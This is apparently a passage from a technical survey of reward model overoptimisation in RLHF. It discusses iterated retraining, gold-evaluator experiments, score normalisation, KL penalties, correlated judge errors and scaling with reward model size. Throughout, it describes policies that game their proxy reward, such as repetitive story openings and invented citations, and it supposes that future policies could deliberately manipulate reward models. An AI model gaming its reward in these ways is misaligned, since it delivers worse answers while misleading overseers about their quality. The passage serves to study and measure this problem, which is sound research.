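Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran such an experiment in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 or 160 million. In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, a 7B gold model labelled the better answer in each pair, and the researchers trained a new reward model on the labels. The policy then trained for 6,000 PPO steps. They ran four rounds, nearly always with eight random seeds. The same gold model scored the policies in every round.

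Retraining the reward model helped. When the policy was optimised against the first reward model, its gold score fell below zero once its KL distance passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at large distances. The gains shrank after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained. In every round, the distributions of proxy and gold scores diverged at high KL distances, so a newly trained reward model also becomes unreliable, but more slowly.

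Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all the rounds so far gave the best results. But the fourth reward model was trained on answers from more recent policies and also on four times as much data as the first, so this result doesn't separate the two effects. Gao and colleagues had found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons performed close to chance. If a similar threshold applies here, the first reward model was below it and the pooled ones soon were not. The runs that used only the newest comparisons test the effect of fresh answers better, because the amount of data stayed the same. They also avoided the collapse but did not do as well as the pooled runs, so fresh answers and more answers both seem to help.

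The 160M reward models consistently led to higher gold scores than the 70M ones. The difference was largest when the policy trained on an ensemble, meaning the average or minimum of the scores from all the reward models so far. With 70M models, ensembling did not match pooling the data, but with 160M models it nearly did by the fourth round. Two sizes that differ by a factor of 2.3 can't establish a trend, and both are very small by current standards.

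The policy each round starts from also affects the results. Returning to the original fine-tuned policy each time was the most reliable choice. When the researchers continued from the latest policy, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score did not get above zero in the third or fourth. Starting each round from a weighted average of the previous round's initial and final weights led to steady improvement, but the runs that had gone most badly wrong did not recover.

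This result fits the formula poorly, because the formula describes continuing from the latest policy, which did worst. However, the rounds were long. The formula divides a given distance into shorter stretches, while Wolf and colleagues trained the policy for 6,000 steps in every round, enough for it to overoptimise before they retrained the reward model. Their result suggests that the reward model has to be retrained before the policy overoptimises.

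Repeatedly retraining the reward model is also not guaranteed to converge. Wolf and colleagues use a definition from research on predictions that change what they predict: a reward model is stable if retraining it on the answers of the policy it produced gives back the same reward model. A known theorem guarantees convergence to a stable reward model under certain conditions, including that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's answers. This condition can fail with PPO, where a small change in the reward model can cause a large change in the answers.

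### Updating the reward model at every step

Wolf and colleagues still freeze the reward model within each round. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) update theirs after every policy update. Retraining a whole reward model that often would take too much compute, so they keep its language model frozen and train only the final scoring layer and a small added module. The module feeds the policy's internal activations into the score, and its weight grows over the run.

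The method uses no new human labels. For each prompt, the reward model trains on the answers it scored highest and lowest, treating the highest as the better answer. A second loss term spreads the scores within a group further apart. Accuracy on a test set of preferences rose from 72.3% for the ordinary frozen model to 78.6% after a run with an 8B Llama policy, even though a reward model that ranks a bad answer first will train itself to do so more firmly. Huang and colleagues attribute the gain to extra information from the policy's activations.

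They also tested a version that updates only the scoring layer, without the activations. The algorithm in these runs compares each answer's score with the average of the others to the same prompt:

| Reward model | Chat, 8B Llama policy: win rate corrected for length | Summaries, 2.8B Pythia policy: win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Scoring layer updated | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| Scoring layer and activation module updated | 34.5% | 81.6% |

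On chat, updating the scoring layer accounts for 2.6 of the 6.1 points gained. On summaries, the same update reduces performance by 8.4 points. Updating a reward model is therefore not always better than freezing it, and comparing only the first and last rows doesn't show whether the updating or the extra input caused the change.

*Cooper* (2025) also trains the policy and the reward model together, but takes its labels from outside the reward model. Answers that a rule-based checker accepts are usually correct, so they make reliable training examples. *Cooper* reports less reward hacking than with a fixed reward model. The approach works only on tasks where a rule can check the answer.

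The reward can change even when the reward model is fixed. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026), a language model periodically reads the policy's recent answers and writes penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to encourage. A judge then applies the penalties to every answer. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone kept raising the score it gave, but results on outside benchmarks eventually declined. With the penalties, training could continue for longer and ended with better results. The penalty list is part of the reward, so describing such a run as using a "frozen reward model" would be misleading about the objective, even though the model's weights don't change.

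### Comparing runs when the reward model has to change

If the reward model must change during a run, researchers can hold the retraining procedure constant instead. Every run then retrains the reward model after the same number of policy steps, collects the same number of comparisons, starts each new reward model from the same base and combines old and new data in the same way. The reward models will still differ between runs, so the experiment shows only which policy or method does better under that retraining procedure, not which does better with the same reward model.

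Saved reward models allow a stricter test. If run A retrains its reward model three times, run B can use A's saved versions at the same steps, so that both policies are trained on the same sequence of objectives. This favours A, because those models learned from its answers, so the researcher should also replay B's sequence in A. The design is crossed as before, but with sequences of reward models in place of single ones.

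To test whether fresh comparisons help, a study also needs a control in which the frozen reward model is trained on as much data as the retrained one gets in total, all of it from the initial policy's answers. Without that control, the study can't separate the benefit of fresh data from the benefit of more data. The pooled runs of Wolf and colleagues have this problem.

Training rewards from before and after a change of reward model are not comparable. The old and new versions should both score the last answers from before the change, $y_0$. If $y_1$ are the answers after it and bars stand for averages, the change in reward splits into two parts:

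$$\bar r_{\text{new}}(y_1) - \bar r_{\text{old}}(y_0) = \underbrace{\big[\bar r_{\text{new}}(y_1) - \bar r_{\text{new}}(y_0)\big]}_{\text{policy}} + \underbrace{\big[\bar r_{\text{new}}(y_0) - \bar r_{\text{old}}(y_0)\big]}_{\text{scorer}}.$$

Suppose the average reward drops from 2.0 to 1.2 after the reward model is retrained, and the new reward model gives the old answers an average of 0.9. The policy has improved by 0.3 on the new scale, but the change of reward model lowered the average by 1.1. With a method like that of Huang and colleagues, the reward model changes at every step and one of its loss terms is designed to widen the spread of scores, so a rising reward curve is little evidence that the answers are getting better.

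For that reason, one unchanged evaluator has to score the checkpoints from every run and every round. Saving the policy's answers as well as its weights also helps. The surviving script of Raychev and colleagues saves weights every 50 steps, while the policies wrote validation stories every 10 steps. A new evaluator can rescore all those stories, but only the checkpoints with saved weights can answer new prompts.

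## Measuring results with an evaluator kept out of training

The training reward can't reveal its own errors, because training selects for high scores and some answers score highly only by mistake. Suppose the proxy score is $\hat X = X + Z$, where $X$ is true quality and $Z$ is an independent error, both normal with mean zero. Gao and colleagues show that an answer with proxy score $\hat x$ then has an expected quality of

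$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \hat x \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If quality and error have the same variance, half of any gain in the proxy score reflects a real improvement in quality, but only a quarter does if the error has three times the variance. The training reward may climb by two points in both cases, so a researcher cannot tell from that curve which case applies.

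Testing the policy on new prompts with the same reward model would show whether it had memorised its training prompts, but not whether it had learned to exploit the reward model's mistakes, because the reward model would make the same kinds of mistakes on the new prompts.

Gao and colleagues give an example from best-of-n sampling with a small, 12M reward model. The question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers to choose from, the reward model picked "A sponge", which it scored 0.23 and a much larger model scored 0.48. With a hundred, it picked a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which it scored 0.90 and the larger model scored −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a definition of a pothole, and both scores were fairly high. Because results for a single question vary this much, researchers average over many prompts.

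### The gold-evaluator procedure

Ideally, people would judge the answers. But Gao and colleagues wanted to measure small differences at many points in many runs, which would have taken a very large number of human labels. They used a large reward model in place of the people. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a large model and freeze it. This is the gold evaluator, and within the experiment its scores define true quality.
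2. Collect pairs of answers to the same prompts and have the gold evaluator pick the better answer in each pair.
3. Train smaller reward models, the proxies, on these labels. Keep some pairs back to test their accuracy.
4. Optimise a policy against one proxy.
5. Have the gold evaluator score the policy's answers to held-out prompts at regular intervals, without passing those scores to the training algorithm.

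The gold evaluator still influences training indirectly, since the proxies learn from its labels. The researchers chose this design so that they would know exactly what each proxy should have learned and could measure its errors.

Two recent studies use larger models. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studied how the achievable gold score depends on the number of comparisons. Raychev and colleagues applied the procedure to LLM judges and creative writing.

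| | Gao and colleagues, 2022 | Aouad and colleagues, September 2026 | Raychev and colleagues, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold evaluator | 6B reward model from InstructGPT | 70B reward model built on Llama | 32B Qwen3 judge trained on Reddit votes |
| Proxies | 3M to 3B, GPT-3 family | 0.6B to 4B, Qwen3 family | 0.6B to 14B, Qwen3 family |
| Labelled pairs | 100,000, with 10% held out | Up to 300,000 | About 22,000 |
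| Source of the answers in those pairs | The policy | The policy | Reddit users |
| Optimisation | Best-of-n and PPO | Best-of-n and reweighting of sampled answers | Online DPO |
| Unit of the result | Gold score | Gain in gold standard deviations | Elo rating |

Raychev and colleagues trained their judges on labelled stories written by people, but the judges scored stories written by a language model from the first step of policy training. In the other two studies, the proxies started out scoring the kind of text they had been trained on. A judge's failure in the creative-writing runs may therefore have begun before the policy drifted.

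The gold evaluator's size relative to the proxies also matters, because a proxy close to it in size and family may copy its quirks as well as its good judgement, and both would count as success. The largest proxy is half the size of the gold evaluator in Gao and colleagues' study and about a seventeenth of its size in Aouad and colleagues'.

The labels are also more consistent than human ones. Gao and colleagues always marked the answer with the higher gold score as better, because sampling labels from the gold model's probabilities gave noisier results. Aouad and colleagues tried both methods. Sampling changed about a third of the 300,000 labels, but their main trend remained, with a slightly looser fit.

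Best-of-n experiments need only one large pool of answers per prompt. Let $N$ be the size of the pool, and let $g_{(i)}$ be the gold score of the answer with the $i$-th lowest proxy score. That answer wins a random draw of $n$ answers if the draw includes it and the other $n-1$ all rank below it. The average gold score of the winner is therefore

$$\hat R(n) = \sum_{i=n}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{N}{n}}\, g_{(i)}.$$

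For a pool of four answers and $n = 2$, the weights are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. This weighting let Aouad and colleagues estimate the whole curve up to $n = 8{,}192$ from 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. The estimate is least reliable at $n = 8{,}192$, where it depends on a single answer per prompt.

### Putting scores on one scale

Reward models can differ in the spread of their scores as well as in the average, so a larger gain in raw score can be a smaller gain in standard deviations. Suppose one model's average score rises from 1.2 to 4.2 during training, and another's rises from −0.3 to 0.5. The raw gains are 3.0 and 0.8. If the scores of the same set of answers have a standard deviation of 2.0 under the first model and 0.4 under the second, the gains are 1.5 and 2.0 standard deviations.

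Gao and colleagues recentred all scores on the initial policy's average and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one. They also rescaled each proxy so that its score differences matched the gold model's probabilities as closely as possible. This was necessary because the all-or-nothing labels used to train the proxies did not show how close many of the pairs were. Aouad and colleagues measured every gain from the average score at $n = 1$ and divided the gold gains by one fixed standard deviation.

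Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, put all their reward models on one scale:

$$z = \frac{r - \bar r_{\text{ref}}}{s_{\text{ref}}},$$

where $\bar r_{\text{ref}}$ and $s_{\text{ref}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of a model's scores on a reference set. The set contained answers to held-out prompts from all three of their starting policies, and it stayed the same throughout. Normalising each run on its own answers would have erased the result, because every run would then average zero.

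With proxy and gold in the same unit, one can calculate the share of the proxy gain that the gold score doesn't support:

$$1 - \frac{\Delta z_{\text{gold}}}{\Delta z_{\text{proxy}}}.$$

After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the share of the proxy gain not matched by a gain in the gold score was between 41% and 66%, depending on the policy and the reward model. Part of this share may be unavoidable. If proxy and gold scores have a correlation of 0.8 and the proxy's errors are pure noise, the gold score rises by 0.8 for each point of proxy gain, so the share is 20% even without any drift. A share that grows during training is better evidence of overoptimisation than a large share alone. In one run, it grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600.

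Raychev and colleagues fitted Elo ratings separately for each judge and for the gold evaluator. Between steps 320 and 460, one 4B policy's rating rose from 1808 to 1972 according to the judge that trained it and fell from 803 to 501 according to the gold evaluator. The opposite directions are informative, but the gap between 1972 and 501 is not, because the two ratings come from separate fits.

### At what point to compare runs

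That 4B policy also shows how much the choice of comparison point matters. Its judge was a 4B model that Raychev and colleagues had trained to reason before giving a verdict. They trained an identical policy against the off-the-shelf version of the same judge:

| Gold Elo of the policy | Trained judge | Off-the-shelf judge |
|---|---|---|
| At step 450 | 577 | 414 |
| At step 460 | 501 | 542 |
| At each run's peak | 803 | 542 |

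At step 460, training the judge seems to have been useless or slightly harmful. Ten steps earlier, the policy with the trained judge would have won about 72% of comparisons, and at the peaks about 82%. Each column is a single run, so the late reversal could be chance. Even so, reporting only step 460 would have led to the opposite conclusion from reporting the peaks.

Comparing at equal steps is simple and suits a team with a fixed training schedule. But one reward model may take the policy to its peak sooner than another, and equal steps don't mean equal compute. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used 32 GPUs to train the policy and another 32 to run the reasoning judges. Each run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours. A judge that gives its verdict directly needs much less compute.

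The peak gold score shows how good a policy the reward model could produce if somebody knew when to stop. Aouad and colleagues used it as their main measure, taking the best $n$ for each proxy. A developer without a gold evaluator can't find that peak, so the score at the end of the run may be a more realistic measure for them. The choice affects the results of Raychev and colleagues' eight matched comparisons. Policies trained by verdict-only judges lost an average of 60 Elo points between peak and end, and those trained by reasoning judges lost 130. The verdict-only advantage is therefore 70 points larger at the end than at the peak.

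A run's peak score also tends to be too high, because the highest of many noisy measurements is usually a lucky one. If a run's true score never changed and each of its 47 snapshots had an independent error of 30 Elo points, the highest measured score would still be about 65 points too high. This bias is larger for runs with noisier scores. Averaging the five best snapshots, as Raychev and colleagues also did, only reduces the bias, while choosing the snapshot on one set of prompts and scoring it on another removes it.

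Equal proxy scores are useful for comparing two algorithms that optimise against the same reward model. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike at equal proxy scores than at equal KL distance, although reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold score. Equal proxy scores from two different reward models mean little, however, because one model may simply give higher scores to the answers that the trained policies write.

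A researcher can avoid most of these problems by publishing the whole gold curve for every run and choosing the main comparison point before seeing any of the curves.

### What KL distance and the KL penalty can show

KL distance can't be used to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-n, because it counts every change in the policy, including changes that don't affect the reward. Suppose training makes a policy open every answer with a phrase that used to open 1% of them, and changes nothing else. If the reward model gives the phrase no weight, the proxy score stays the same, but the KL distance is $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats, about the same as for best-of-270.

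Reinforcement learning uses far more KL distance than best-of-n because each step changes a policy that earlier steps have already changed, while best-of-n picks from answers the initial policy writes. The gold curve for best-of-n also has a different shape, $d(\alpha - \beta d)$, without the logarithm in the reinforcement learning formula.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n at 4 nats, close to the limit of their best-of-256 samples, to test whether reinforcement learning helps a policy exploit a reward model from its own family. They found no sign that it does. However, reinforcement learning had probably done much less optimising than best-of-n at 4 nats. Their result is more convincing because they also followed the reinforcement learning runs to 64 nats, where the effect was still close to zero.

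Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty while keeping the policy and the reward model at 1.2B parameters each. At a given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same whatever the penalty. A stronger penalty made the run settle at a shorter distance, so it acted like stopping early. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between proxy and gold. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

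If it holds, two runs with different penalties can be at different points on the same curve, and comparing them at the same step would make one reward model look more robust than it is. A flat gold curve is ambiguous for the same reason. Wang and colleagues saw gold scores level off without falling and attribute this to their KL penalty. In one exploratory run with a weaker penalty, the gold score fell by 0.067 standard deviations after its peak.

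Stopping early helps only a run that would otherwise go past its peak. In online DPO, a coefficient controls how strongly the policy is kept near its starting point. When Raychev and colleagues lowered this coefficient from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1122. The strongest setting was evidently limiting the policy's improvement long before overoptimisation became a problem. Liu and colleagues found no benefit from a KL penalty and trained without one.

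Lambert describes the penalty as reducing overoptimisation at a given KL distance, but Gao and colleagues did not observe this. Other methods may do better. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) tries to keep the policy among answers that resemble the reward model's training data, rather than close to the initial policy. This avoided overoptimisation at KL distances where policies trained with an ordinary penalty had already begun to fail. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the ordinary penalty is limited because it restricts the allowed policies without correcting the proxy's errors.

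### When the gold evaluator is wrong too

Let $p$ be the proxy score of an answer, $g$ its gold score and $q$ its true quality, all on one scale. The proxy's total error is

$$p - q = (p - g) + (g - q).$$

A gold-evaluator experiment measures only the proxy's errors relative to the gold evaluator. The proxy learned from the gold evaluator's labels, so it may also have learned the gold evaluator's mistakes, and a policy that exploits those mistakes will raise both scores. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

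The risk is considerable in the creative-writing study, where the gold evaluator, the judges and the policies are all Qwen3 models. The gold evaluator agreed with the Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs, but people wrote those stories, and its accuracy on heavily optimised stories is unknown. Like the judges that did best under it, it gives verdicts without reasoning. With a 4B policy and a 4B verdict-only judge, 94% of the stories at the highest-rated snapshot began with the same line. Most human readers would probably lower their ratings for this repetition more than the gold evaluator did.

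Raychev and colleagues checked their main result with a second judge, a 235B Qwen3 model. It compared stories from 4B policies trained with verdict-only judges against stories from 4B policies trained with reasoning judges, with each policy taken at its run's gold peak. The comparison used 40 prompts for each size of training judge, 4B and 14B. The policies trained with verdict-only judges won 17 of 40 comparisons with the 4B judges and 25 of 40 with the 14B judges, or 42 of 80 overall (52.5%, with a 95% interval from 41.7% to 63.1%).

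Raychev and colleagues call this inconclusive, and it can't settle which policies are better. But the gold ratings put the verdict-only side ahead by 135 and 269 Elo points in these two settings, which corresponds to about 60 wins out of 80. The second judge's results suggest a smaller advantage, if any. The gold gaps also have wide intervals, and the second judge used different criteria and was shown each pair in only one order. It's also another Qwen3 model that answers without reasoning, so even a clear win wouldn't have ruled out shared errors.

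Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. If $n$ judges are about equally accurate and each pair of them has an error correlation of $\rho$, they carry as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 4.8. In up to 28% of their comparisons, a difference between two systems was significant only if one ignored the shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a higher correlation of 0.39, and all nine judges were wrong together on 5.1% of the items. Independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole test. Disagreement among the judges can't expose these cases, as *Evaluator Ensembles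 Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out, because there is no disagreement.

The usual precaution against a known bias is to take the gold evaluator from a different model family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared judges' verdicts with answer keys and found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same family or provider. If a judge would give the same wrong answer as the model, it marks that answer as correct.

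Liu and colleagues therefore chose a 120B OpenAI model as the gold evaluator for judges built on Qwen3, although some of their policies still learned to produce answers that this evaluator overrated. Wang and colleagues averaged two gold reward models, one built on Qwen3 and one on Llama, and checked them against judges from two other model families. The gold models agreed with each other on 91% of pairs and with the outside judges on 85% to 87%. Both gold models come from the same developer's series, so shared training data could explain some of their closer agreement.

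Keeping the gold evaluator out of training matters as much as choosing it well. In a later experiment, Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy score with the gold score for a random 2% of training answers, and added a large penalty if the proxy had overrated the answer. The unsupported share of the proxy gain fell from 41% to 20%, but the outside judges' preference for the trained policy over the initial one barely changed, at 67.2% with these checks and 66.6% without them. Wang and colleagues had anticipated that using the gold score in training could make it a less reliable measure, so they made the outside judges' preferences their main result.

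### Answer keys and human raters

An answer key doesn't depend on a language model's judgement of what is correct. In the maths runs described earlier, it exposed the wrong answers that the judge accepted. Checking answers against it takes almost no compute, so researchers can use it at every checkpoint. However, it works only for questions with a definite answer, and it doesn't measure whether an explanation is clear.

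Human raters can judge stories and advice, and their mistakes differ from those of the models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLM judges and a cheaper type of automatic judge agreed with each other more than with human labels, so human ratings add information that another automatic judge may not. But raters often disagree, and they can be fooled. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

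The main problem is the number of human comparisons needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 52.5%, a study needs about 3,100 independent comparisons. Raychev and colleagues' main analysis covers 16 runs with about 47 snapshots each, so even 100 comparisons per snapshot would require about 75,000 in total.

A cheaper option is to use people to correct the gold evaluator. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted examples for measuring the judges' accuracy and shared errors. Suppose the gold evaluator prefers a new policy in 70% of 2,000 pairs, and people rate a random 300 of them. On those 300, the gold evaluator prefers the new policy 71% of the time and people prefer it 62% of the time. The corrected win rate is

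$$70\% + (62\% - 71\%) = 61\%.$$

The rated answers should come from the trained policies being compared, because the gold evaluator may be accurate on the initial policy's answers but wrong on the trained policies' answers. Each comparison also needs its own correction, since the gold evaluator may score one policy's style too highly. If people and the gold evaluator disagree on a quarter of the 300 pairs, the corrected figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Halving that margin takes roughly four times as many human ratings.

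## Choosing the size of the reward model

If one gold evaluator scores every run, a researcher can vary only the reward model's parameter count and measure how answer quality changes. Gao and colleagues published such a sweep in October 2022, and most later claims about reward-model size derive from it.

### The 2022 parameter sweep

Gao and colleagues varied the proxy reward model from 3 million to 3 billion parameters while keeping the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and the training set at 90,000 comparisons. They also trained two smaller proxies, but excluded them because they did barely better than chance and did not fit the trend. The results therefore apply only to reward models large enough to learn something from the comparisons.

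They optimised against the proxies with best-of-n sampling and PPO. Larger proxies raised the peak gold score and moved the peak to a greater KL distance from the initial policy.

The two formulas mentioned earlier fit the gold scores $R$ well, with $d$ again standing for the square root of the KL distance:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d).$$

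In both, $\alpha$ controls the early rise and $\beta$ the later downward pull. The constants differ between the two methods, so an $\alpha$ from best-of-n can't be compared with one from reinforcement learning.

No theory produced these formulas. Gao and colleagues tried several and kept the ones that worked. The reinforcement learning formula has an obvious flaw, since its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, and they expect it to fail close to the starting point. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1 + d)$ removes the flaw, but that version predicted the later parts of the curves much worse. A power of $d$ in place of the logarithm also gives a finite slope, at the price of a third constant. The best fits used a very small power, and a small power behaves almost like a logarithm anyway:

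$$\lim_{\gamma \to 0} \frac{d^{\gamma} - 1}{\gamma} = \log d.$$

As the proxy grows, $\beta$ falls smoothly under both methods, by about the same amount for each tenfold increase in parameter count. In best-of-n, $\alpha$ also changes smoothly with size, but in reinforcement learning it hardly changes, so the researchers could use a single $\alpha$ for all the proxies and model the effect of size through $\beta$ alone.

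Gao and colleagues also tested the best-of-n formula on new data. They chose it when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran an experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and report that the formula predicted the new scores accurately. The extrapolation was smaller than the sixtyfold increase in n suggests, because $d$ grew only from 2.4 to 3.2, about 30%. They tested the reinforcement learning formula by fitting it to the early part of each curve and checking it against the rest. This test was less strict because they had already seen the complete curves when they chose the formula.

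### Where the gold score peaks

The formulas can tell a researcher how far to optimise and what gold score to expect there. The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n,

$$\frac{dR}{dd} = \alpha - 2\beta d = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

The maximum gold score occurs at a distance of $\alpha/2\beta$. The caption to the original paper's plot of predicted peaks mistakenly gives this expression as the maximum score itself.

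For reinforcement learning,

$$\frac{dR}{dd} = \alpha - \beta \log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta d^*.$$

The last step follows because $\log d^* = \alpha/\beta - 1$, which makes the bracket in $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$ equal to $\beta$.

Here is an example with invented but plausible numbers. Suppose $\alpha = 0.6$ and a larger reward model lowers $\beta$ from 0.24 to 0.20. The peak moves from a KL distance of about 20 nats to about 55, and the peak gold score rises from 1.08 to 1.48. Along the way, the two policies would score as follows:

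| KL distance, in nats | Gold score with the smaller reward model ($\beta = 0.24$) | Gold score with the larger reward model ($\beta = 0.20$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 1.08 | 1.34 |
| 55 | 0.88 | 1.48 |
| 150 | −0.02 | 1.21 |

A team that stopped at 5 nats would see a gap of 0.07 and might conclude that size hardly matters. At 150 nats, the policy trained against the smaller reward model has fallen back to its starting quality, while the policy trained against the larger one is still far better. The gap grows in proportion to $d \log d$, so the measured benefit of a larger reward model depends heavily on how hard the policy is optimised against it.

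The same relative change in $\beta$ affects the peak gold score less in best-of-n than in reinforcement learning. With $\alpha = 0.6$ again, lowering $\beta$ by a sixth, from 0.12 to 0.10, raises the best-of-n peak from 0.75 to 0.90, or 20%. The same relative reduction raised the peak by 37% in the reinforcement learning example. The best-of-n peak also moves from 6.25 nats to 9, so reaching it takes about 22,000 samples per prompt instead of about 1,400. Few teams have the compute to draw 22,000 samples per prompt, so a best-of-n experiment with a good reward model may end before the gold score begins to fall.

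The trend in $\beta$ can't continue forever. If each tenfold increase in size lowered $\beta$ by 0.04, the next would take it to 0.16 and raise the predicted peak by 1.02, to 2.50, whereas the previous increase raised the peak by only 0.40. Four more after that would bring $\beta$ to zero, where the predicted peak is infinite. Because the sweep ends at 3 billion parameters, we can't tell from it where the trend flattens, and extrapolating the formula to a reward model of 70 billion parameters would be a guess.

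### Why size should matter

One reason a larger reward model may help is that less noise in the proxy's scores makes selection more effective. By the formula given earlier, the share of a proxy gain that carries over to quality is the variance of quality divided by the sum of the variances of quality and error. This is exact if quality and error are normally distributed, and Gao and colleagues prove that it is nearly exact if quality is normal and the errors are small and bounded. Suppose a small reward model's errors have the same variance as quality, and a larger model halves that error variance. The share rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so a proxy gain of 3 points brings 2 points of quality instead of 1.5. In the normal case, the small model would pick the better of two random answers 75% of the time and the larger one 80%. Halving the error variance again would raise the share to 0.8, so each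 further halving helps less.

Such noise can't explain why the gold score eventually falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to unfamiliar answers, and also describe it as the reward model's failure to account for something relevant. For example, a reward model might be unable to recognise made-up citations but have learned that citations usually go with good answers. This does little harm while the policy rarely invents citations. Once optimisation favours citations of any kind, invented ones multiply and quality drops. A larger reward model that recognises some of them would remove part of the incentive to invent them.

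Gao and colleagues link each of the two explanations to one of the coefficients. The proxy score grows roughly linearly with $d$, and they interpret the difference between its slope and $\alpha$ as the loss caused by noise. They attribute $\beta$ mostly to failures on unfamiliar answers, so they interpret its decline in larger reward models as a gain in robustness. This is a reasonable interpretation, but none of their experiments varied noise and unfamiliarity separately, so there is no evidence linking either coefficient to its proposed cause.

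Reading $\alpha$ as noise in the reward model also has a difficulty. One would then expect $\alpha$ to vary with reward model size under both methods or under neither, but it varies clearly only in best-of-n. This may be partly because $\alpha$ measures different things in the two methods. In best-of-n, $\alpha$ is the slope of the gold curve at the start. In reinforcement learning, the slope at the start is infinite, and $\alpha$ is the gold score at a distance of exactly 1 nat, since $\log 1 = 0$. A constant $\alpha$ therefore means that the fitted curves for all sizes pass through the same point early in training, as in the first row of the table above. It doesn't show that small and large reward models are equally noisy.

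### Limits of the original experiment

The policies, the proxies and the gold evaluator were all GPT-3 models. Gao and colleagues say only that the curves looked similar on WebGPT, a question-answering task in which a model can browse the web, and they give no fitted constants. They mostly kept the default PPO settings and warn that other settings could produce different trends. The drawbacks of using a gold evaluator in place of people, discussed in the previous section, also apply here.

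They also found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score. A straight line looked right for best-of-n but did not fit well, and the fits for both methods underestimated the score at large distances. This matters because a developer without a gold evaluator can see only the proxy curve.

Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and wrote that the laws may break down once policies are capable enough to do so. A policy that finds errors by trial and error should do gradually less damage as $\beta$ falls. But a policy that works out what the reward model will accept could find an error early in training, at a small KL distance, and a smooth curve fitted to weaker policies would not predict this.

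### Replications with open models

Coste and colleagues repeated the size comparison in 2023 with Pythia, a family of openly available language models. They used a policy with 1.4 billion parameters and reward models with 7 million, 44 million and 1.3 billion, all trained on comparisons for the same 46,000 prompts. A reward model with 7 billion parameters served as the gold evaluator. The best-of-n curves, averaged over five random seeds, resembled the original ones. This is a useful check because the models and data were different, but the agreement is only qualitative, since they did not fit $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and so did not test the logarithmic trend.

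Overoptimisation was hard to see with clean labels, even with 12,500 samples per prompt. They therefore show the size curves for reward models trained with a quarter of the labels flipped, an error rate they chose to resemble disagreement among human raters. At 12,500 samples, $d$ is 2.9, just short of the peak for the better reward model in the best-of-n example above. The lack of a visible fall with clean labels may therefore be due more to the sampling budget than to the reward models.

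Their PPO results are harder to interpret. They compared final gold scores after 3,000 steps, except with the largest reward model (1.3B), which they gave 6,000 steps because the policy changed more slowly when trained against it. Stopping at 3,000 steps would have measured that policy at an earlier stage of optimisation than the others, but training it for longer mixes the effect of reward model size with that of extra training. Plotting all three gold curves against KL distance avoids having to choose the number of steps at which to compare them.

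Studies can report different sizes for nearly the same reward model, so comparing them needs care. Coste and colleagues made their 44M reward model from the 70M Pythia model by replacing the layer that predicts words with a single output. Wolf and colleagues, in the retraining experiments described earlier, started from the same published 70M checkpoint but called the result a 70M reward model. The discrepancy is large because the layer that predicts words holds more than a third of the parameters in a model this small. Its share is much smaller in models with billions of parameters.

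Wolf and colleagues also found that their larger, 160M reward models led to a higher gold score when each round of training started from a blend of earlier policy weights. They suggest that a larger reward model leaves less damage for the next round to undo, but they didn't measure that damage separately.

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues came closest to repeating the original design with current models. They compared two learning rates in pilot runs, where every comparison favoured the same one, and then used that rate for all their proxies, from 0.6B to 4B, in the main experiments. Checking the learning rate first is helpful in a size sweep, because a rate that suits only the small models would make the large ones look worse than they are.

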